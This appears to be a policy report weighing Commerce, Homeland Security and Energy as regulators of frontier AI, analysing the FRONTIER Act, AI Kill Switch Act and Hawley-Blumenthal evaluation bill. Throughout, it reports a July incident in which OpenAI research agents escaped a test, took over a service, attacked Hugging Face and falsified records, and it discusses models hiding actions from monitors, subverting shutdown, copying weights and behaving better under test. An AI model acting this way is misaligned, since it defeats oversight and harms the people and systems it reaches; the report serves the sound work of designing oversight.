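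The bill does not define loss of control. If the term covered the agents' takeover of an OpenAI software service, which staff discovered on July 5, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, the day agents reached the internet again. But OpenAI could have argued that it had regained control by taking the service offline and had nothing to report.

The bill's other duties depend on a developer's size. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that they do. They must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also let a licensed outside organization assess whether their safety measures are good enough.

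The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds, so a company could comply with a weak framework. The outside assessors are the main check on this. They could examine the largest developers' records and systems, and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

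### The power to stop a model

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. If the danger was too urgent to warn the developer first, the order could take effect as soon as officials delivered it. This provisional order would last up to 45 days. After that, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

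Developers would get some protection too. A developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would also have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones. But a court could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. That would prevent a lawsuit from delaying an urgent shutdown, though a developer could lose weeks of work to a mistaken order before a judge reviewed it.

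The Secretary could use the order only against a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that. To stop OpenAI's tests in July, the Secretary would have had to show that the agents might soon do something far worse.

The order would also do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them on the restricted activity. It would probably not cover a cloud company that found an escaped copy on its servers, because that company would not be working with the developer.

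Another provision would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent the administration from using informal pressure or an unrelated law for that purpose, as critics say it did in June. But it would also leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary alone, who would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. If the Secretary failed to act, no other agency could step in.

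### An office without a budget

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions section. That official would have 180 days to write several sets of rules and build a confidential system for incident reports. But the bill authorizes no general funding and gives the office no special hiring powers. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale.

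The post also notes that the bill never mentions CAISI. The Under Secretary might therefore have to recruit a second group of AI experts, even though CAISI's already work in the same department. The Secretary could assign CAISI's staff to help, but the bill does not require it. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not be subject to Senate confirmation.

The bill might also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and safety audits. It is unclear whether the word "new" exempts existing laws like California's SB 53. If not, those laws could become unenforceable as soon as the bill passed, while developers would have a year to publish the federal safety frameworks.

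The table compares the FRONTIER Act with a plan that OpenAI published in June.

| Part of responsibility | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Names loss of control as a reportable incident | Names loss of control as a severe risk |
| Jurisdiction over developers | Covers development, release and internal use | Mainly covers public release, with periodic reviews of internal use |
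| Right to information | Incident reports, audits and risk summaries | Evaluation before release, and incident reports on deployed models |
| Power to set standards | Minimum rules for developers' own frameworks | CAISI develops standards with companies |
| Power to order a stop | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Duty to respond to incidents | Must review developers' reports, but need not act | None |
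| Staff and money | Almost none | Calls for permanent funding and faster hiring |

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its plan about five weeks before its agents reached the internet on their way to Hugging Face. The plan would make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

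CAISI could recommend fixes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a reply from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this rule would bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. It suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

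Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that ignored CAISI's advice would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and could be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most of the framework but not for the worst risks, since a lawsuit cannot undo a loss of control.

Khan also points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop ways to measure the most serious risks with help from the companies it tests. Some of that help is unavoidable, because most of the experts work at those companies. But Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say. Otherwise, the government could end up endorsing standards that the industry wrote for itself.

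The July attack exposed another gap in the blueprint. Companies would have to report incidents involving "deployed models", but the main model behind the attack was an internal research model. Unless "deployed" includes that kind of internal use, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack under its own plan.

OpenAI has an interest in an evaluator that cannot stop it from releasing products. That does not make the plan wrong, and many of its ideas for funding and staffing CAISI are good. But Anthropic, which has a similar interest, proposed a stronger system eight days later. As Khan describes it, the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of any that failed.

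### The case for Commerce

CAISI already has experts and working relationships with the leading developers. According to Gold, much of the industry thinks CAISI should be the government's point of contact for testing. Some officials would rather use the NSA, but others told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. An engineer at an AI company can discuss a strange test result much more easily with CAISI than with an intelligence agency.

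However, companies trust CAISI partly because it cannot fine them or delay a product, so they risk little by cooperating. Some might share less if CAISI gained those powers, so a regulator also needs a legal right to information.

The department's other advantage is that it already enforces binding rules on exports and ocean fishing. Its export control bureau could use CAISI's findings in its decisions, but being in the same department does not ensure that it will. Gold reported that Anthropic complained the June restrictions on its models were not grounded in technical facts.

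NIST has some experience with compulsory investigations. Under a 2002 law, it can send teams to find out why a building failed, and the teams can enter the site and subpoena evidence. It used that law to investigate the collapse of the World Trade Center. Congress could give NIST similar powers for serious AI incidents. This is an especially good precedent because NIST's building investigators recommend changes but do not regulate builders, so they have no rules of their own to defend.

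### The case against Commerce

Regulation would still be a big change for NIST. Its web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), describes the agency's work as research, testing, guidelines and helping people apply best practices. NIST usually develops standards by consulting industry until most people agree. That produces standards companies will use, but a regulator sometimes has to act within hours and over a company's objections.

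The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by creating an office outside NIST. CAISI's scientists could then keep companies' cooperation while the new office enforced the rules. But the office would depend on CAISI's technical advice, so the bill should specify how the two would work together.

Commerce also has a legal duty to "foster, promote, and develop" American business (15 U.S.C. 1512). A Secretary who helps AI companies win foreign customers might also have to decide whether to shut down one of their models. The FAA had a similar conflict when it was responsible for both promoting air travel and keeping it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people.

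Commerce can still be a useful regulator despite the conflict, since it already restricts exports that American companies would like to sell. But the threat in those cases usually comes from a foreign buyer, whereas a loss-of-control threat would come from a leading American company. Stopping that company could help a Chinese competitor.

Political interference is a more immediate problem. The White House silenced CAISI even though its work was voluntary and its budget was small. The White House would have more reason to interfere with an office that could stop a major company's most valuable model. The Commerce Department also seems to have little influence over AI policy now. The Commerce Secretary is not among the four leaders listed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

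A president could also use a stronger Commerce regulator to punish or reward particular companies. IFP, which wants a much larger CAISI, would have it mainly advise officials and companies. One of IFP's criteria for new policies is that they should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. But advice alone would leave a developer free to continue a dangerous test.

### Could a Commerce bill pass?

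None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee's bill has drawn the most support, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.

The Hugging Face attack led to one effort to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language and have a committee take up the bill in September. A containment rule would fill an important gap, because the bill covers risk reporting and assessment at length but does not specify how developers should isolate the agents they test.

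The Senate was no faster. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire with this Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could also try to attach parts of it to an annual defense authorization act, as supporters of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act did in 2022.

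The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will take the majority in January, and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political group that supports AI safety, told Gold in August that he expected major AI legislation within eight months.

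### What Congress would need to add

The FRONTIER Act is a good starting point for a Commerce regulator because its reporting rule and shutdown power cover internal use. Congress would need to add a budget, special hiring powers and a clear role for CAISI. It should also define loss of control and require the Under Secretary to act on serious reports as well as review them. A lower threshold for short orders would let officials pause a test for a few days after an escape without having to predict 50 deaths.

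Protecting the office from political pressure would be harder. Senate confirmation would give Congress a say in who ran it, but the president could still fire that person. A law requiring that CAISI's full findings go to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees would probably protect it more. The White House could still pressure the staff who wrote the findings, but Congress would notice if it stopped the reports.

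## Should Homeland Security have the job?

The main alternative to a Commerce regulator is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI model that had escaped control. DHS is a reasonable choice for that emergency role because it already plans for disasters and helps victims of cyberattacks. But it has much less experience judging whether a model is dangerous, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would do most of the work, has lost more than a quarter of its staff since January 2025. The bill also might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

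### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company would have to follow the bill's rules if it offers such a system to others, for instance as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those thresholds would cover the leading developers but not a startup with a powerful new model and few customers. Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a model can escape before it has earned anything. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could bring in more companies.

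Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a single account and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
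- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. The trigger doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it is much easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires a catastrophic risk.

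| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, even a harmless one | A foreseeable catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside a company | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
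| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for deliberate violations |

The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written, because the FRONTIER Act would let only the Commerce Secretary act against an imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could act on smaller incidents but might have to leave the largest to Commerce.

### One order, from report to compliance

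Suppose a company sells an AI agent that electric utilities use to schedule repairs. The company's engineers find that the agent has been switching off the logs that their monitoring software reads. There has been no power outage, and nobody knows why the agent did it.

This is a covered incident because the agent interfered with monitoring. The company may take up to 15 days to report it, which is far too long when agents like OpenAI's can take over machines within hours. But suppose this company calls DHS the same day. CISA questions the engineers and can subpoena documents and testimony if they hold something back.

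The Secretary must then consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Here, the Secretary might suspend the agent's access to the utilities and leave the company's chatbot alone. The bill sets no deadline for the consultation or the decision.

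The company must carry out the order, save the model's weights and operating records for investigators, and warn the utilities as far as it can. It then confirms to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA has to check this, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises, because a shutdown can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't stop the court from suspending the order while it hears the case.

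If the company refuses to comply, DHS can fine it only after giving notice and offering a hearing. A fine of $20 million a day would ruin a company that only just met the revenue threshold, since its revenue might be about $1.4 million a day. The largest developers could afford to hold out longer. In an emergency, it would probably be faster for the attorney general to ask a federal court to enforce the order.

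### Where a shutdown order would work

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on computers its developer owns or rents. Customers reach the model through the developer, so the developer can cut them all off at once. Anthropic did this in June, when export controls barred foreign users and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

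If a model had already copied its weights to other computers, the order, like one under the FRONTIER Act, would bind the developer but probably not a cloud company unknowingly hosting a copy. The FBI would still have only the warrants and voluntary requests it has now. The bill offers some help earlier, because it applies as soon as a model gains unauthorized access to its own weights. If the developer noticed in time and reported it immediately, DHS could order a shutdown before the model copied anything.

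Open-weight models are harder still, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall every copy. The bill requires CISA to consider how companies release their weights when it decides which systems to cover, but does not specify what a developer of an open-weight model must be able to do. If CISA required such a developer to be able to shut down every copy, it would in effect ban large companies from publishing weights. If CISA required only that the developer be able to switch off its own online service, the downloaded copies would keep running. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who sponsored the bill, has concentrated on the easier case of models whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In an August interview posted by his office as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he based his call for urgency on "advanced closed-weight models".

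A copy on a foreign server would also be out of reach unless the host cooperated. The bill lets DHS investigate abroad where other laws allow it, but a hosting company with no American staff, property or customers could ignore an order. DHS would then have to persuade the foreign government to act.

### Would it have covered the July attack?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably would not cover that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model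 behind most of it.

DHS could have argued that OpenAI's agents were no longer red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. It could also have pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was a version of a product that OpenAI sells. But OpenAI could have replied that the agents were still working on their assigned test, and that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, does not have to take place in a controlled environment. The dispute could have taken weeks to resolve while the agents kept running.

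Congress could fix the problem by limiting the exception to tests that don't affect anyone else's computers. Congress would also need to cover models that companies use only internally, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### The arguments over a government off switch

Supporters point out that no law requires a developer to be able to turn its model off. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. The poll shows strong support for an off switch, but it does not show that voters want DHS to control it.

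The case for a government power rests mainly on what happened in June. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the administration had to improvise with a trade law that gave it no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users around the world. Under his bill, companies would at least know in advance who could give an order and how to appeal it.

Lieu also describes the response as graduated, with a shutdown as the last resort. But the text requires only that the order be proportionate, not that the Secretary try milder steps first. CISA only has to "consider" a graduated system when it writes the rules.

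This makes false alarms a serious worry. Current models sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them, usually with trivial results, and each case could count as a loss-of-control scenario. CISA might receive hundreds of reports about agents that had taken a forbidden shortcut in a spreadsheet. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over such minor cases, but it would not help CISA find the serious reports among them. Clear severity levels would help with that, as long as developers still had to report the minor cases in summary.

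A justified order could also hurt people who depend on the model. A hospital might use it to check prescriptions, and a utility might use it to balance its power supply. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and it could require developers to keep an earlier version ready as a substitute. That would help if the fault is new, but the earlier version might have it too. The bill also leaves the Secretary of Defense off the list of officials DHS must consult, although the military may be using the same model.

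Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over the American models they use. The day before Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A public law with court review should worry foreign customers less than secret pressure does, though some may still prefer a model that no American official can turn off.

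The risk of political abuse is a harder objection to answer. The president can fire the Secretary, who could use a minor incident to punish a company the president disliked. The company could go to court, but an order has no expiry date, so it could stay in force until the case ended. The Secretary must send Congress a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to be public. Congress could copy time limits for both the order and the report from the FRONTIER Act.

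The Secretary can act only once an incident "has occurred", but an incident can be an early sign such as a disabled log, so the last objection, that DHS would act too late, is weaker than it sounds. The bigger weakness is that DHS would depend on developers to notice those signs. The bill does not require tests before release or regular inspections of a company's monitoring. It also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so a company could be attempting one for the first time when DHS orders it.

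### Is the department ready?

CISA would bring some strengths to the job. Its operations center takes reports of cyber incidents around the clock, and its staff work with the power companies, hospitals and water systems that an escaped model might attack. Even after the cuts, it has about 80 times as many employees as CAISI.

Very few of those employees evaluate frontier models. CISA's AI work has mostly concerned protecting AI systems from attackers and using AI to defend networks. CISA would need help from CAISI to decide whether an AI agent had hidden its intentions from a monitor. The bill requires DHS to consult the Commerce Secretary, but it does not mention CAISI or authorize money for CISA to hire its own experts.

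The department once had an expert group to call on. In April 2024, it set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November, the board published a framework for using AI safely in critical infrastructure. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, ending the board after about nine months. The board was never a regulator, and with so many company leaders on it, it would have been a poor judge of whether to shut down one of their models. But it gave the department regular contact with people it might need in an emergency.

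CISA has shrunk since then. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*, it had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 by March 2026. That month, acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that more were leaving during a five-week shutdown of the department. In August, Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work.

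The administration has been inconsistent about rebuilding CISA. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA needed about 600 new people, The Record reported, but most of the hiring would wait until the Senate confirmed a director. By September, about 250 people had tentative job offers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Yet the president's budget for 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 positions. The cut is $707 million in a budget summary but appears to be $361 million in another budget document, CyberScoop reported. House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion for the agency, which Democrats called a cut of $250 million, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

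An agency in that position would struggle to write a complex AI rule in 90 days, especially since it has missed its deadline for the cyber-incident reporting rule by more than a year. DHS also has a discouraging record with a similar power. In 2007, it began regulating security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack, and Congress let it order plants to shut down if they kept breaking the rules. More than four years later, the department had not approved any plant's security plan. The program eventually improved and moved to CISA, but its legal authority expired in July 2023 after Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote to renew it.

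### The bill's prospects

Paul may be an obstacle again, because he chairs the Senate committee that would probably handle a Homeland Security bill. Lieu's bill has no known Senate companion. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On September 16, Paul objected when Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. The thresholds in Lieu's bill partly address his concern, because they would exempt most medical software, though not the frontier model it might run on.

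*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance in the autumn. In late November, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the House agenda from January.

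## Should the Energy Department have the job?

The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and thousands of scientists with security clearances, so they could test frontier models on a scale that CAISI and CISA cannot match. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in such tests. But the bill would not let the department stop a dangerous model, and the department also promotes AI and uses it heavily. The laboratories are a good choice for testing models, but another agency should decide how to act on the results.

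### What the bill would require

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program for AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 reporting rule. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms could produce a risky model with less computing power. The Secretary could propose a new definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

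Every covered developer would have to take part and hand over what the program needed on request, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its system or give anyone outside the company access to it. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

A developer would not have to pass the tests, though. The ban applies only to developers that fail to cooperate, so a company could take part, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The program would only recommend ways to contain it.

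The tests would measure how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control and scheming. The bill lists seven forms of loss of control, ranging from disobeying instructions to subverting a shutdown mechanism. One is operating "beyond the scope intended", which could cover a chatbot writing a poem. Because the definition only determines what evaluators look for, the main drawback of its breadth is wasted effort. The same definition would be dangerous in a bill that authorized shutdown orders.

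Scheming means that a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for instance by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. That would cover a model that deliberately did badly on a test, and probably also the OpenAI agents that falsified some of their own records.

Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would analyze test results on risks such as self-replication, recommend standards and licensing rules, and suggest whether Congress should create a new office or agency. The program would also develop options for managing AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would therefore have Energy investigate the risks temporarily and leave the choice of a permanent regulator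 for later.

### What the bill leaves out

The restriction on deployment does not apply to internal use. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research group that warns about superintelligent AI, supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal deployment. A company does become a covered developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could ask about an unfinished model, but would first have to know that it existed. OpenAI could also have argued that the research model behind most of the July attack did not meet the bill's requirement that a model be meant for "interstate or foreign commerce".

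At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Apollo Research founder Marius Hobbhahn recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Mandatory evaluations would close the gap better than asking companies for documents.

The bill also does not require incident reports, so OpenAI would not have had to report what its staff found on July 5. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release "is not enough" and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards, according to Biometric Update.

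The bill also provides no new money, as the blog post Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed. The department would have to pay for the tests with money from other work.

### Where the bill stands

The senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists that referral as the latest action, and there was no public sign of a committee vote by early December 2026.

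The sponsors tried to revive it after the July attack. In September, they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a wider bipartisan bill before the election.

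The Energy bill, like the other AI bills, will expire with this Congress on January 3, and no direct successor has appeared. Hawley has announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, but it concerns lawsuits and criminal penalties, not testing. In October, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

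### Why choose Energy?

In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the sponsors argue for federal testing but don't explain why Energy should do it. The likely reason is the department's resources. Its 17 national laboratories had more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill. Most do not study AI, but even 1% of them would be a team of 400, many times the size of CAISI.

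The Energy Department's laboratories also have more freedom than CAISI to compete for experts on pay, though they can't match the leading AI companies. Universities and companies run 16 of the 17 laboratories under contract, so most of the scientists are not federal employees and the usual limits on federal salaries don't apply to them.

They also have secure places to run dangerous or secret tests. In June 2026, the department's nuclear security agency, the NNSA (2026), announced a cloud computing system for secret nuclear weapons data that it had set up with Amazon. Most civilian agencies would need years to build anything similar.

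The laboratories' most relevant experience may be with nuclear weapons. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories' scientists have had to judge, without setting one off, whether aging warheads would still work. They use computer simulations, experiments on individual parts and records from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Teams from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design warheads, also check each other's conclusions.

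An agency judging AI faces a similar problem, because nobody can safely let a frontier model escape to see what it does. It too would have to combine partial evidence from simulations and tests, and a second team could look for mistakes. But warheads obey well-understood physics and change slowly, whereas developers release new AI models every few months and often can't explain why the models behave as they do. A model, unlike a warhead, may also recognize a test and behave better during it.

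### What the laboratories have tested

In the best-known tests, which began in April 2024, the NNSA tried to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot program later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. The detailed results are not public.

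The work did lead to a practical safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025. This AI system sorts conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy or medicine (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)). According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it, and the NNSA checked the results.

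The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of them were dangerous. Real conversations, by contrast, rarely involve nuclear weapons. When Anthropic used the classifier on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East, but a second review identified them as harmless. It also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

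The laboratories have also worked on biological risks. PulseAugur's *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience AI safety research* describes a project to develop tests of what frontier models could do in biology.

These projects are good evidence that the laboratories can work with AI companies on secret and dangerous subjects. But they concern people misusing a model. None tested whether a model would leave its test environment, copy itself or attack a company without being told to.

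The work with Anthropic was also politically vulnerable. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on military use. At the time, Claude was available to staff across Lawrence Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). The statement did not mention the safety tests. A law requiring testing should therefore also bar officials from stopping the tests over an unrelated dispute.

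### Weapons experts and AI behavior

The strongest objection to choosing the Energy Department is that knowing how a nuclear bomb works does not help a scientist understand why an AI agent deceives its monitor. Studying that requires people who have built and attacked frontier models, and most of them work at AI companies or small groups such as METR. The bill would also have the program measure risks to civil liberties and labor markets, which are even further from weapons physics.

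The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) from Senator Luján's office claimed that the Energy Department had the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency. That may have been true, but the document was promoting a bill that would have given the department more AI work, and it predates CAISI. Using AI for science is also different from testing whether AI is safe. For example, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) examined how large language models could help nuclear researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

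The laboratories could learn to test for loss of control, since they already have computer scientists and security experts. They would need to hire a core group of alignment researchers to lead the tests. CAISI could share its methods with them. In November 2024, CAISI set up a joint task force on the national security risks of AI that included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories.

### The Genesis Mission

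Energy also has a conflict of interest because it leads the Genesis Mission, a program that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The mission aims to secure American "technological leadership", according to the department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated). The program is worth $5 billion, and Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

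The laboratories are important users of the technology they would judge. In June, the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that it had used AI to develop quickly and cheaply. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* reported that Los Alamos had also agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. If Los Alamos scientists found that an OpenAI model was likely to escape, their colleagues might have to stop using it. An Energy Secretary who had promised quick results from the Genesis Mission would not welcome that finding.

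The Energy Department would have a conflict of interest in regulating AI because it has its own AI program. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power. But as a user of AI, the department also has good reasons to want honest tests, because a misbehaving agent could damage a laboratory's research or steal its secrets. The conflict is more serious when the department has to decide whether a company may continue training or releasing a model, since a strict decision could slow the department's own program.

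### Secret results and inexperienced regulators

Classified tests protect information about weapons, but mistakes and political pressure are harder to notice in them. Senators have already complained about secrecy in federal testing. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against agencies that had revealed little about how they tested AI models.

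The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for independent assessments "to the extent feasible", but those would be classified too. A better rule would classify only the parts that need to be secret, such as tests of whether a model could help build a bomb. Tests of whether a model tries to escape usually don't need to be secret, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes many such results. Cleared members of Congress could review the classified parts.

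The department also has little experience regulating software companies. It does set binding efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators, and it can fine its own contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. But it is used to dealing with laboratories it owns and funds, not with private companies that might challenge its demands in court. The bill does not help much, because it sets a large daily fine without explaining how the department would impose it or how a company could appeal.

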